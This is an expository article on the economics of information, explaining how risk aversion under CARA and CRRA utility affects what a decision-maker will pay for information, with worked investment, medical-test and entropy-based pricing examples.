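# The value of costly information to a risk-averse decision-maker under CARA and CRRA utility

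## Expected utility, risk aversion and learning before a choice

The value of information is what a decision-maker gains by learning something relevant before making a choice. An oil company, for example, can pay for a seismic survey before deciding whether to drill. The payment is certain, but the benefit is uncertain because the survey may not change the decision. How much to pay therefore depends partly on the decision-maker's attitude to risk, which economists usually describe with either a constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) or a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility function.

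### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Expected utility theory goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944. A utility function u attaches a number to each level of final wealth w. If a risky prospect X leaves the decision-maker with wealth x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

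E[u(X)] = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and the decision-maker picks the prospect for which this sum is largest. Levin (2006), in *Choice under Uncertainty*, proves that anyone with complete and transitive preferences behaves this way if those preferences also satisfy two axioms. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change slightly. Independence, the more controversial of the two, requires that mixing two prospects with the same third one never reverses their ranking.

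These axioms fix u only up to its origin and scale. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes no choice. A gain of "0.07 units of utility" therefore means nothing by itself, and most calculations in this field end by converting utility back into wealth. The usual tool is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount C that gives the same expected utility as the risky prospect:

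u(C) = E[u(X)].

A risk-averse decision-maker prefers receiving the expected value of any gamble for certain to taking the gamble. This holds exactly when the utility function u is concave, meaning that each additional dollar adds less utility than the last. The certainty equivalent C is then below the expected value, and the difference between them is the risk premium.

The size of the premium depends on how sharply u bends. The second derivative u″ measures the bend, but rescaling u changes it, so Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt divided it by the slope. The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion is A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is R(w) = wA(w). A(w) is measured per dollar, while R(w) has no units. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1992), a reprint of a 1964 article, is the standard reference.

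The premium a person would pay to avoid a small risk is about half the variance times absolute risk aversion, A(w). Adding a small gamble with mean zero and variance s² to wealth w gives expected utility of roughly u(w) + ½s²u″(w). Paying a sure premium π instead gives roughly u(w) − πu′(w). The two are equal when π = ½A(w)s². For large risks, Pratt showed, and Levin also proves, that one person has the higher A at every wealth level if and only if that person has the lower (or equal) certainty equivalent for every gamble.

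### CARA and CRRA

CARA utility is u(w) = −exp(−bw) with b > 0. Its derivatives are u′ = b·exp(−bw) and u″ = −b²·exp(−bw), so absolute risk aversion A(w) equals b at every wealth level. CRRA utility is u(w) = w^(1−g)/(1−g) for positive w, or ln w when g = 1. Its derivatives are u′ = w^(−g) and u″ = −g·w^(−g−1), so A(w) = g/w and relative risk aversion R(w) = g. Risk tolerance, the reciprocal of absolute risk aversion, is constant at 1/b under CARA and proportional to wealth, at w/g, under CRRA.

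Each family has an invariance property that does most of the work in later derivations. Suppose X has certainty equivalent C under CARA, and add a sure amount k to every outcome. Then

E[−exp(−b(X + k))] = exp(−bk) · E[−exp(−bX)] = −exp(−b(C + k)),

so the new certainty equivalent is C + k. Sure wealth shifts it one for one, and the risk premium stays put. Under CRRA, multiply every outcome by a positive number t instead:

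E[(tX)^(1−g)]/(1−g) = t^(1−g) · C^(1−g)/(1−g) = (tC)^(1−g)/(1−g).

The new certainty equivalent is tC. With log utility the same step reads E[ln(tX)] = ln t + ln C.

The decision-maker has an even chance of ending with wealth of 50 or 150, in thousands of dollars, so mean wealth is 100. The table pairs values of b and g that imply the same absolute risk aversion at this mean.

| b (per thousand dollars) | Certainty equivalent under CARA | g | Certainty equivalent under CRRA |
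|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 93.8 | 0.5 | 93.3 |
| 0.01 | 88.0 | 1 | 86.6 |
| 0.02 | 78.3 | 2 | 75.0 |
| 0.05 | 63.7 | 5 | 59.3 |

The CRRA figure is lower in every row because g/w rises as wealth falls, which gives the bad outcome more weight. The two families differ further when wealth changes. Adding a sure 100 to both outcomes raises the certainty equivalent from 88.0 to 188.0 for b = 0.01 and from 86.6 to 193.6 for g = 1, because a CRRA decision-maker is less averse to the same gamble when richer. Doubling both outcomes doubles the certainty equivalent for g = 1 to 173.2 but raises it to only 156.6 for b = 0.01.

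To judge which behaviour is more realistic, Levin asks whether someone who would accept an even chance of losing a tenth of their wealth or doubling it would still accept when richer. Under CRRA, the answer does not depend on wealth. Under CARA, oddly, a person with b = 0.01 per thousand dollars accepts this very favourable gamble when poor but rejects it once their wealth passes about $693,000. In portfolio choice, a CARA investor puts the same number of dollars into a risky asset at every level of wealth (MIT OpenCourseWare slides, 2015), whereas the scaling property implies that a CRRA investor puts in the same fraction of their wealth.

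CARA survives this objection because it is so easy to compute with, above all when outcomes follow a normal distribution. If X has mean m and variance s², then E[exp(−bX)] = exp(−bm + ½b²s²), and the certainty equivalent is

C = m − ½bs²,

a formula that lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare also give. The small-risk approximation is exact here for risks of any size.

### Why free information cannot hurt

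To bring learning into the picture, let the world be in one of several possible states. The decision-maker does not know which, and holds a prior, a probability p(k) for each state k. An information source is a rule giving the probability P(s|k) of each signal s in each state. Once a signal arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

q_s(k) = p(k)P(s|k)/P(s), where P(s) is the overall probability of signal s.

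Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses the example of a medical condition that affects 1 person in 100 and a test that is right 95 per cent of the time. A positive result raises the probability of the condition from 1 per cent to only about 16 per cent, because most positives come from the many healthy people. A negative result lowers it to about 0.05 per cent. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs, is again 1 per cent. The expected posterior always equals the prior, because multiplying q_s(k) by P(s) and summing over signals gives the sum of p(k)P(s|k), which is p(k). Nobody can therefore expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction.

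Now let v(q) be the highest expected utility that the decision-maker can reach when holding belief q. For any one action, expected utility is a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states, with the beliefs as weights, and so it is a linear function of q. The decision-maker takes the best action available, which makes v the upper edge of a collection of straight lines (or planes, with more than two states). Such a function is convex. By Jensen's inequality the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the average posterior is the prior, so

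Σ P(s)v(q_s) ≥ v(p).

The left side is expected utility with the information and the right side is expected utility without it. The inequality also follows from a simpler argument. Let a₀ be the best action under the prior. A person who ignored every signal and chose a₀ would have expected utility v(p). Someone who responds to the signals can always do the same, and may do better. The inequality is strict only if a₀ is no longer a best choice after some signal with positive probability, so information that changes beliefs but never the choice has no value.

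Suppose a decision-maker with log utility may either take the gamble in the table or keep 100 for sure. At even odds the gamble is worth 86.6, so the person declines. Accepting is worthwhile only if the probability of the good outcome exceeds ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time moves that probability to 0.6 or 0.4. Both are below the threshold, so the forecast is worthless to this person. A forecast that is right 75 per cent of the time moves the probability to 0.75 half the time, and expected utility rises by 0.065. Such a gain can be measured in wealth by the buying price, which is the most the person would pay for the forecast beforehand, or by the equivalent wealth gain, which is the gift that would raise expected utility by the same amount.

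An additional signal of the same kind can also be worthless. In an exercise by Liang, two states are equally likely, guessing the state correctly pays 1, and each signal is right with probability 3/4. One signal raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A second independent signal adds nothing, because if it agrees with the first the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees the two cancel and either guess is equally good. A third raises the payoff to about 0.84, because the decision-maker can then follow the majority. The second signal becomes useful if it is biased towards whatever the first one indicated, which makes disagreement rarer but more informative. With the strongest bias the exercise allows, the pair yields 0.875, more than three independent signals.

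I. J. Good published the theorem on free evidence in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. The theorem requires that the information cost nothing and that the decision-maker be free to disregard it. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points to a less obvious premise, that the decision-maker is certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Someone who doubts this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence. The models of costly information below assume this certainty, so in them the only reason to decline information is its price.

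### Comparing information sources

The statistician David Blackwell gave the classic way to compare two sources of information. Under his definition, source α is more informative than source β if α gives at least as high an expected utility as β in every decision problem and for every prior. This is equivalent to a purely statistical condition called garbling. β is a garbling of α if one could produce β's signals by adding noise to α's, where the noise does not depend on the state. For example, reading two test results and forgetting the second is a garbling of reading both.

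Garbling cannot make a source more useful, since anyone holding α could add the noise themselves and act as though they held β. The converse, that β must be a garbling of α if α is at least as useful in every decision problem, is harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gives a new proof, and removes the restriction. Convexity links this result to the previous argument, because α is more informative than β exactly when its posteriors give an average at least as high for every continuous convex function of beliefs. A smaller class of functions would not suffice because, as *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) notes, every convex function made of finitely many linear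 pieces is the value function v of some decision problem.

The ordering leaves most pairs of sources unranked, because it places one source above another only if the first is at least as valuable in every decision problem. Suppose there are three equally likely states. One source reveals whether the state is the first, and another reveals whether it is the second. Someone paid 1 for saying correctly whether the state is the first gains 1/3 from the first source and nothing from the second. For someone paid 1 for saying correctly whether the state is the second, the gains are reversed. Neither source is a garbling of the other, so the ordering does not rank them.

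More pairs of information sources can be ranked if the comparison covers fewer decision problems. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes Lehmann's ordering, which considers only problems in which higher actions suit higher states. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2011), in *Entropy and the value of information for investors*, restrict both the utility functions and the available investments, and for a given prior they obtain a complete ranking based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Outside such classes, a source's value cannot be determined without specifying the prior, the utility function and the choice at hand.

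### Normal beliefs

Information sources can be ranked in one important setting. The unknown is a single number θ, such as the mean return on an asset, with a normal prior, and the signal is θ plus independent normal noise with mean zero. The posterior is then also normal. Liang gives the updating rule in terms of precision, the reciprocal of variance: the posterior precision is the sum of the prior precision and the signal's precision, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the signal, weighted by their precisions.

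Suppose an investor expects a return of 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The variance is 16 and the precision 0.0625. An analyst then estimates the return at 10 per cent, with an error whose standard deviation is 2 points, giving a precision of 0.25. The posterior precision is 0.3125, so the variance falls to 3.2 and the standard deviation to about 1.8 points. The posterior mean is (0.0625 × 6 + 0.25 × 10)/0.3125 = 9.2 per cent. A second independent estimate of the same quality would raise the precision to 0.5625 and reduce the variance to about 1.8. Both estimates add the same precision, but the first reduces the variance by 12.8 and the second would reduce it by only 1.4.

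The posterior variance does not depend on what the analyst reports, so the investor knows before paying how much uncertainty will remain and is unsure only about the posterior mean. Before the report, the posterior mean is normally distributed with mean 6 and variance 16 − 3.2 = 12.8, the prior variance minus the posterior variance. A more accurate source leaves a smaller posterior variance, so it makes the posterior mean more variable. For a forecaster whose utility is minus the squared error, the value of the signal is also 12.8.

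Adding independent noise to a normal signal is a garbling and lowers its precision. Any two normal signals about a single unknown can therefore be ranked in Blackwell's sense, and the more precise one is better for every decision-maker. Precision can then be treated as a quantity of information that is bought by the unit. With two unknowns, one signal may be more precise about the first and another about the second, so signals can't always be ranked this way.

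## Risk aversion when the stake is fixed

Greater risk aversion does not always make information more valuable, even though information reduces uncertainty. Eeckhoudt and Godfroid (2000), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information*, give an example in which the value of information falls as risk aversion rises, contrary to what they call a common belief among economists and business people. Gould (1974) had already cast doubt on that belief in *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information*. Hilton (1981) drew the early findings together in *The Determinants of Information Value*. Some features of an information source have a consistent effect on its value, but features of the decision-maker and of the decision do not.

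The cause is easiest to see when the stake is fixed, meaning a person can accept or refuse a project but cannot change its size.

### One investment at different levels of risk aversion

In *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases*, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2017) consider an asset that costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, so a buyer gains 9 or loses 1. The investor has CARA utility with coefficient b and can pay to learn the outcome for certain before deciding whether to buy.

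An informed investor buys the asset only when it is going to pay. Before the fee, this gives 9 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the certainty equivalent is

C₁ = −(1/b) ln[0.9exp(−9b) + 0.1].

Investing without information has the certainty equivalent

C₀ = −(1/b) ln[0.9exp(−9b) + 0.1exp(b)],

and refusing has a certainty equivalent of 0. Under CARA a sure payment lowers the certainty equivalent one for one, so the buying price is C₁ minus the larger of C₀ and 0. For someone who would otherwise invest, this is

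(1/b) ln{[0.9exp(−9b) + 0.1exp(b)] / [0.9exp(−9b) + 0.1]},

and for someone who would otherwise refuse, it is

−(1/b) ln[0.9exp(−9b) + 0.1].

Without information, the decision-maker switches from investing to refusing where C₀ = 0, at b of about 2.30 (very nearly ln 10). The third column of the table gives the buying price, and the last column gives the price for a variant in which the loss is 82 instead of 1.

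| b | Uninformed choice, loss of 1 | Buying price, loss of 1 | Buying price, loss of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | Invest | 0.10 | 8.10 |
| 0.1 | Invest | 0.22 | 7.64 |
| 0.231 | Invest | 0.50 | 6.70 |
| 0.5 | Invest | 0.93 | 4.41 |
| 1 | Invest | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 2.30 | Almost indifferent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.6 | Refuse | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Refuse | 0.23 | 0.23 |

With the possible loss fixed at 1, the most an investor would pay for the information rises and then falls as risk aversion, b, increases. A risk-neutral investor would pay up to 0.10, the expected saving from avoiding a one-in-ten chance of losing 1. This maximum price reaches 0.50 at b = 0.231 and is almost 1 by b = 1. It cannot exceed 1 for an investor who would invest without the information, because the information saves at most the stake. Past b = 2.30, it declines roughly as 2.30/b. Cabrales and colleagues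 set the fee at 0.50. Investors with b below 0.231 then invest without the information, those with b between 0.231 and about 4.6 buy it, and those with higher b neither buy it nor invest.

The price an investor would pay for the information rises with risk aversion up to b = 2.30 and then falls, because the information improves a different outcome on each side of that point. Below it, the investor would invest anyway and get 9 or −1. The information replaces the −1 with 0, giving a narrower spread, which a risk-averse investor prefers. Above it, the investor would refuse without the information and get 0 for certain. The information adds a chance of 9, which widens the spread. Paying for it is then a gamble, because the investor loses the fee if the answer is bad.

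Lawrence's *Attitude towards risk, prospect variability, and the value of imperfect information* separates the effect of information on expected wealth, which is all a risk-neutral person cares about, from its effect on the variability of wealth, which a risk-averse person also cares about. At b = 0.231, the information raises expected wealth by 0.10 and lowers the risk premium by 0.40, from 1.80 to 1.40. At b = 4.6, it raises expected wealth by 8.10 but also raises the risk premium from 0 to 7.60. Both investors have a buying price of 0.50, the first mainly because the information lowers the risk premium and the second because it raises expected wealth.

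If everyone would refuse without information, only the widening effect remains. In another example from Cabrales and colleagues, a businessperson can fund a start-up that is developing an electric car. The research fails with probability p. Success brings a gain of G and failure a loss of L, and G(1 − p) is less than Lp, so that even a risk-neutral person stays out. The buying price of perfect information is then

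−(1/b) ln[(1 − p)exp(−bG) + p].

This is the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays G or nothing, so it falls as b rises. L does not appear in the formula because the investor never takes the loss. The last column of the table shows the same pattern for a loss of 82, which makes the expected return slightly negative. The price there falls from 8.10 at risk neutrality, and it equals the price in the other column from the point where that column's investor also begins to refuse the investment. Kihlstrom's *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information for Investors* (2022) surveys models in which more risk-averse investors value information less. It includes the theorem of Cabrales and colleagues that less risk-averse investors buy more information, which is discussed in the next section.

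### Accepting or refusing in general

The pattern holds well beyond these numbers. Mehrez (1985), in *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, shows that for a class of projects with an expected value of zero or less, a risk-neutral person will pay at least as much for perfect information as a risk-averse one. Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, compare any two people who face the same uncertain investment with known initial wealth. The more risk-averse person values perfect information less if both would refuse the investment uninformed, and more if both would accept it.

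They also study partition information, which reveals only that the outcome lies within some set. The result for perfect information carries over if both people would refuse, but may not if both would accept. Suppose an investment loses 10 with probability 0.1, loses 1 with probability 0.3 and gains 20 with probability 0.6, and a forecast reveals only whether the small loss will occur. The forecast is worth 0.30 to a risk-neutral investor, 0.48 at b = 0.09 and 0.35 at b = 0.18, although all three would invest without it. Avoiding the small loss narrows part of the spread, which at first raises the forecast's value as b increases. But the investor also pays the fee when the large loss occurs, which the forecast does nothing to prevent. At higher b, this worst case dominates and the value falls.

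Lawrence gives a sufficient condition under which no risk-averse customer will pay more for a forecast than a risk-neutral one. Checking it requires only calculations for a risk-neutral person, which is useful to a forecasting firm because it rarely knows its customers' utility functions. The condition holds if the risk-neutral person's expected wealth after each signal is at least as spread out as their final wealth without the forecast, once the difference in means has been removed. This is a strict condition because expected wealth after a signal leaves out any risk the signal does not resolve.

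Delquié (2008) explains in *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* that the more strongly someone prefers one of the options beforehand, the less likely a signal is to change their mind. The value of a source, measured in utility, is therefore greatest when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options. The buying price is also greatest at indifference if utility is linear or, subject to a restriction, exponential. In the first example above, the price stops rising exactly where the investor becomes indifferent.

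An insurance example in De Lara and Gossner's *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) illustrates the same point for weak signals. A CARA decision-maker chooses how much cover to buy without knowing how likely a loss is. A little information is worthless to someone who would clearly not insure. It is worth most at a loss probability of about 0.334, where the person is indifferent between no cover and a substantial amount. Someone already buying cover would only adjust it slightly, so the gain is an order of magnitude smaller than the adjustment. Willinger's *Risk Aversion and the Value of Information* (1989) also traces the effect of risk aversion to a "local" property, which it applies to a simple portfolio model.

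### Diagnostic tests

A medical test is a simple setting for a general proof because a patient is either sick or healthy and is either treated or not. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, measure health in quality-adjusted life years. Without treatment, a sick patient has health h₀ and a healthy one has h₁, which is higher. Treatment raises a sick patient's health by d but lowers a healthy patient's by c, through side effects. A treated sick patient is still worse off than a treated healthy one. The patient is sick with probability p, the test is always correct, and its value is the amount of health the patient would give up to have it.

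A patient who cannot take the test accepts treatment if p is above a threshold,

[u(h₁) − u(h₁ − c)] / {[u(h₀ + d) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₁) − u(h₁ − c)]}.

For a risk-neutral patient, the threshold is c/(c + d). More risk-averse patients have a lower threshold because treatment narrows the gap between the two possible outcomes. Going untreated is the risky choice here, as investing was in the earlier example.

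One patient has utility u, and a second, more risk-averse patient has utility φ(u), where φ is increasing and concave. Suppose p is low enough that neither would accept treatment without the test, and let r be the most that the first patient would pay for it. At price r, the possible results with the test are h₀ + d − r and h₁ − r. Without the test, they are h₀ and h₁. Since r is positive but less than d, buying the test raises the bad result and lowers the good one, and the cumulative distributions of the two prospects cross exactly once.

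Bleichrodt and colleagues then apply a 1987 theorem by Ian Jewitt on distributions that cross once. With only two results, a short argument is enough. Let z be a health level between h₀ + d − r and h₁ − r, and let k be the slope of φ at u(z). Because φ is concave, φ(u) − ku rises with health up to z and falls beyond it. Buying the test at price r moves both results towards z, so it raises the expected value of φ(u) − ku. By the definition of r, it leaves the expected value of u unchanged, so it must raise the expected value of φ(u). The more risk-averse patient therefore gains from the test at price r and would pay more than r for it.

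If p is high enough that both patients would choose treatment without the test, the conclusion reverses, and the more risk-averse patient would pay less than s for the test. The uninformed results are h₀ + d and h₁ − c. The test spares healthy patients the treatment, so after a payment of s, which is less than c, the results are h₀ + d − s and h₁ − s. The bad result is now lower and the good one higher, a wider spread that makes the test worth less to the more risk-averse patient.

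Between the two thresholds, only the more risk-averse patient would accept treatment without the test. The value of the test to this patient falls as p rises, because the test helps only if it shows that treatment is unnecessary. Its value to the other patient is still rising, because the test helps only if it finds the disease. The two curves therefore cross once. The more risk-averse patient values the test more than the other patient does when p is below the crossing point, and less when p is above it.

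Suppose that without treatment the sick have 5 years of health and the healthy have 20. Treatment adds 4 years for the sick and takes 2 years from the healthy. A risk-neutral patient accepts treatment once the probability of disease reaches 33 per cent, and a CARA patient with b = 0.1 per year accepts it at 13 per cent. When the probability is 10 per cent, the test is worth 0.40 years to the risk-neutral patient and 1.16 to the CARA patient. At 40 per cent, it is worth 1.20 and 0.71 years respectively. The two patients value the test equally at a probability of about 26 per cent.

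The proof is more general than earlier work, which assumed CARA utility, relied on numerical examples or compared only risk-neutral with risk-averse patients. The result still requires two possible health states and a perfect test, because the single crossing can fail when information is partial, as it did for the three-outcome investment.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also propose an "ex post" measure, which always rises with risk aversion. Let C be the patient's certainty equivalent without the test. Good news leaves the patient with h₁, a gain of h₁ − C, while bad news leaves them with h₀ + d, a loss of C − (h₀ + d). Weighting the gain and the loss by their probabilities gives an ex post value of

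(1 − p)h₁ + p(h₀ + d) − C.

The first two terms are the average health of a tested patient. Only C depends on risk aversion, and it falls as risk aversion rises, so the measure increases. For a patient who would otherwise go untreated, the measure equals pd plus the risk premium, so it is positive even if the treatment is useless and d is zero.

This measure treats the test as removing all the risk in the patient's health. But before the result arrives, the patient might still get bad news, and a risk-averse person takes that into account when deciding what to pay. The ex post value can therefore be far above the buying price. In the first investment example at b = 4.6, the ex post value is 8.10 and the buying price is 0.50.

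The ex post value does correspond to a payment if the amount can depend on the news. Someone who pays h₁ − C after good news and receives C − (h₀ + d) after bad news ends up with C either way, and the average net payment equals the ex post value. People cannot transfer years of health like this, but firms can write such contracts in money. *The Competitive Firm's Willingness to Pay for Information* (Chalfant, Finkelshtain and Gray, 1989) studies a firm that wants a perfect forecast of the price of its product. A fixed fee can understate what the forecast is worth to a risk-averse firm. Under an efficient contract in which the payment depends on the realised price, the value of the forecast rises with risk aversion because part of what the firm buys is insurance.

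### What makes all information more valuable

So far the effect of risk aversion has depended on the prior and on the information source. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks which changes to a decision problem raise the value of every source under every prior. Let v(q) again be the highest expected utility available at belief q, and let V(q) be the same function after the change. In utility units, a source is worth

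Σ P(s)v(q_s) − v(p)

before the change, and the same expression with V in place of v afterwards. The increase in value is therefore the same expression again, with V − v in place of v. By Jensen's inequality it is never negative if V − v is convex. Conversely, if V − v is not convex, some source is worth less than before at some prior.

The same condition applies when people choose their own source and its cost is subtracted from expected utility. If V − v is convex, they never need to switch to a strictly less informative source after the change. With two states, they can choose a more informative one, but with three or more, Blackwell's ordering may not rank the new source against the old one.

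Giving someone another option does not always make information more valuable. Whitmeyer takes a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple break or a displaced break. At first the doctor can only do nothing or apply a cast. Surgery is best only if a displaced break is very likely, so it replaces only one of these options, and only at some beliefs. Adding it makes all information at least as valuable as before. Rehabilitation exercises are instead best at beliefs where the doctor was close to indifferent between the two original options. A weak signal that used to settle the choice at those beliefs can become worthless, because the doctor now prescribes exercises whatever it shows. In general, a single additional option raises the value of all information exactly when it is sometimes the best choice and displaces only one existing option.

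Removing an option that was sometimes the only best choice lowers the value of some information, unless every other option worth choosing is removed too. This standard is demanding because it covers all priors. If the prior is fixed, adding options cannot lower the value of any source as long as a choice that was best under the prior is still best. Expected utility without information then stays the same, and expected utility after a signal cannot fall.

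Changing risk aversion is less likely than adding an option to make all information more valuable. Whitmeyer proves that, with finitely many options, neither an increase nor a decrease in risk aversion will typically do so, and that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs eliminates any exception.

The first investment example shows why. A risk-neutral investor is indifferent between investing and refusing when the probability of success is 0.10, and an investor with b = 0.231 is indifferent when it is about 0.23. If both believe the probability is 0.10, even a weak signal is useful to the first investor, but it is worthless to the second, who would refuse whatever the signal showed. If both believe it is 0.23, the first would invest whatever a weak signal showed, so only the second can use one. Neither investor therefore always values information more than the other does, whether value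 is measured in utility or in money.

The unit does matter for some other changes. Doubling a utility function, for example, doubles the value of information in utility units but leaves the buying price unchanged. Under CARA, a fall in wealth multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor, greater than 1. Whitmeyer therefore finds that lower wealth makes all information more valuable in utility units, although the buying price stays the same.

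De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that every information source is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel one. The person makes one choice in each part, neither choice restricts the other, and the two utilities are added together.

One direction of the proof holds because the signal can help with the added problem and cannot hurt. For the other direction, V − v is convex, so it is the value function of some decision problem, and that is the problem to add.

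The doctor's exercises fail this test because they compete with the existing treatments instead of adding a separate choice. A second investment that depends on the same forecast may also fail it. The profits from both investments add to the same wealth, and the utility of the total is not the sum of two separate utilities unless the investor is risk-neutral. For example, if the second investment hedges the first, it can remove the risk that made the forecast worth buying.

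## Investors who choose the size and direction of their bets

Investors in financial markets can usually choose the size of their bets, and short selling often lets them choose the direction too. Risk aversion then has a more predictable effect than it does on someone who can only accept or refuse a project rather than take a smaller share. If no bet is attractive without information, more risk-averse investors pay less for information, and under CARA and CRRA utility the price has a closed form.

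### The available bets

Let p(k) again be the prior probability of state k. A bet x changes wealth by x(k) in state k, and the investor may make any bet whose expected return under the prior, Σ p(k)x(k), is zero or less. Cabrales and colleagues call these no-arbitrage investments. The investor could make these bets in a complete market, which sells a claim for each state. The claim for state k costs p(k) and pays 1 in that state and nothing otherwise. With two equally likely states, each claim costs 0.5, so the investor can bet any amount on either state at even odds.

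A risk-averse investor without information makes no bet. By Jensen's inequality,

E[u(w + x)] ≤ u(w + E[x]) ≤ u(w),

so the certainty equivalent without information is exactly w. A signal changes the investor's probabilities but leaves the prices alone, because the model assumes an investor too small to move the market. Some bets then become favourable. Buying information means exchanging a sure w for a fee and uncertain winnings, so it always adds risk, as it did for people who would have refused the fixed project.

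### Why less risk-averse investors buy more

Investor 1 is uniformly less risk-averse than investor 2 if investor 1's absolute risk aversion is never higher than investor 2's, even when the two are compared at different wealth levels. The first theorem of Cabrales and colleagues states that this holds exactly when investor 1 has the stronger demand for information, meaning that whenever investor 2 would buy a piece of information for a given fee at some wealth level, investor 1 would buy it for that fee at every wealth level.

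To prove that lower risk aversion implies stronger demand, rescale each investor's utility so that it measures changes z from initial wealth:

U₁(z) = [u₁(w₁ + z) − u₁(w₁)]/u₁′(w₁), and likewise U₂(z).

Both functions have value 0 and slope 1 at z = 0. The logarithm of each slope falls at a rate equal to the investor's absolute risk aversion, so it falls more slowly for investor 1. The slope of U₁ is therefore at least that of U₂ for gains and at most that of U₂ for losses. Integrating the slopes from zero gives U₁(z) ≥ U₂(z) for every z.

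Now suppose investor 2 pays a fee f and makes a bet x that depends on the signal. Without the information, investor 2 would have U₂ = 0, so the purchase is worthwhile only if E[U₂(x − f)] ≥ 0. Investor 1 could pay the same fee and copy every bet, which would give

E[U₁(x − f)] ≥ E[U₂(x − f)] ≥ 0.

Investor 1's preferred bets do at least as well, and investor 1 also has a utility of zero without the information, so investor 1 buys it.

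This last step fails for someone who would take a risky project uninformed. That person already does better than zero without information, so an informed position that beats zero may still be worse than staying uninformed.

The proof of the converse uses very weak signals. Suppose a signal moves the probability of one of two equally likely states up or down by a small amount e. The best bet wins or loses about 2e/A(w). Its expected gain is about 4e²/A(w) and its risk premium is half of that, so the signal is worth about 2e²/A(w). Therefore, if one investor buys every weak signal that another buys, whatever their wealth levels, the first must have the lower absolute risk aversion.

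The theorem applies only when a constant separates the two investors' levels of risk aversion. It therefore does not cover two CRRA investors, whose absolute risk aversion, g/w, takes every positive value as wealth varies. But if both investors have the same wealth, the proof requires only that investor 1 be less risk-averse at each wealth level, and Cabrales and colleagues give this version in an appendix. So if two CRRA investors are equally wealthy, the one with the lower g pays at least as much for information.

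The proof works even if some no-arbitrage bets are unavailable, but it requires that no available bet has a positive expected return under the prior. Without that condition, the conclusion can fail, as the fixed-stake examples showed. Cabrales and colleagues also exclude risk-neutral investors, who would often want to make an infinitely large bet.

### Entropy and divergence

The closed forms depend on how far a signal moves beliefs, which three related quantities measure. The entropy of a belief q is

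H(q) = −Σ q(k) ln q(k).

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. For two states, it is ln 2, or 0.693, at even odds and 0.500 when one state has probability 0.8. Base-2 logarithms would express it in bits.

The relative entropy from p to q, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(k) ln[p(k)/q(k)].

Relative entropy is zero if the two beliefs are the same and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. With a prior of (0.5, 0.5) and a posterior of (0.8, 0.2), it is 0.223 from prior to posterior and 0.193 from posterior to prior. The gap widens as the signal improves. If the posterior rules out a state, relative entropy is infinite from prior to posterior but finite from posterior to prior.

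Alfréd Rényi's generalisation has an order a, which can be any positive number except 1:

D_a(q‖p) = [1/(a − 1)] ln Σ q(k)^a p(k)^(1−a).

As a approaches 1 this becomes the relative entropy d(q‖p), and it never falls as a rises.

### What a CARA investor pays

After a signal, a CARA investor with belief q chooses x to maximise −Σ q(k)exp[−b(w + x(k))], subject to Σ p(k)x(k) = 0. At the best bet, the ratio q(k)exp(−bx(k))/p(k) is the same number L in every state. Taking logarithms, weighting by p(k) and adding up gives ln L = −d(p‖q), so

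x(k) = (1/b){ln[q(k)/p(k)] + d(p‖q)}.

Expected utility is −exp(−bw)·L, or −exp[−bw − d(p‖q)]. The signal has therefore raised the certainty equivalent from w to w + d(p‖q)/b.

Before the signal arrives, the investor averages utility over the possible posteriors q_s. Paying f for the information leaves expected utility unchanged when exp(bf) Σ P(s)exp[−d(p‖q_s)] = 1, which gives

buying price = −(1/b) ln Σ P(s)exp[−d(p‖q_s)].

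Suppose a signal about two equally likely states is right 80 per cent of the time. Either message gives a relative entropy of 0.223, so the price is 0.223/b. With b = 0.01 per thousand dollars, the investor bets about $69,300 on the indicated state, for an expected gain of $41,600. Subtracting the risk premium of $19,300 leaves $22,300, the most the investor would pay for the signal.

An investor with twice the risk aversion b makes bets half as large, so the product bx and the expected utility of the bets stay the same. The certainty equivalent of the winnings also halves. The most an investor would pay for a source is therefore a number fixed for that source times the investor's risk tolerance, 1/b, so all CARA investors in this market rank information sources the same way.

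Kihlstrom traces the CARA result to an unpublished 1985 working paper by Losq and Sobti, in which more risk-averse investors value information less because they invest more conservatively. The general theorem instead relies on uninformed investors bearing no risk, but the scaling argument works even if they do bear risk. If an investor's prior differs from the market prices, some bets are attractive from the start. Doubling the risk-aversion coefficient b still halves every bet, with or without the signal, and so halves the buying price.

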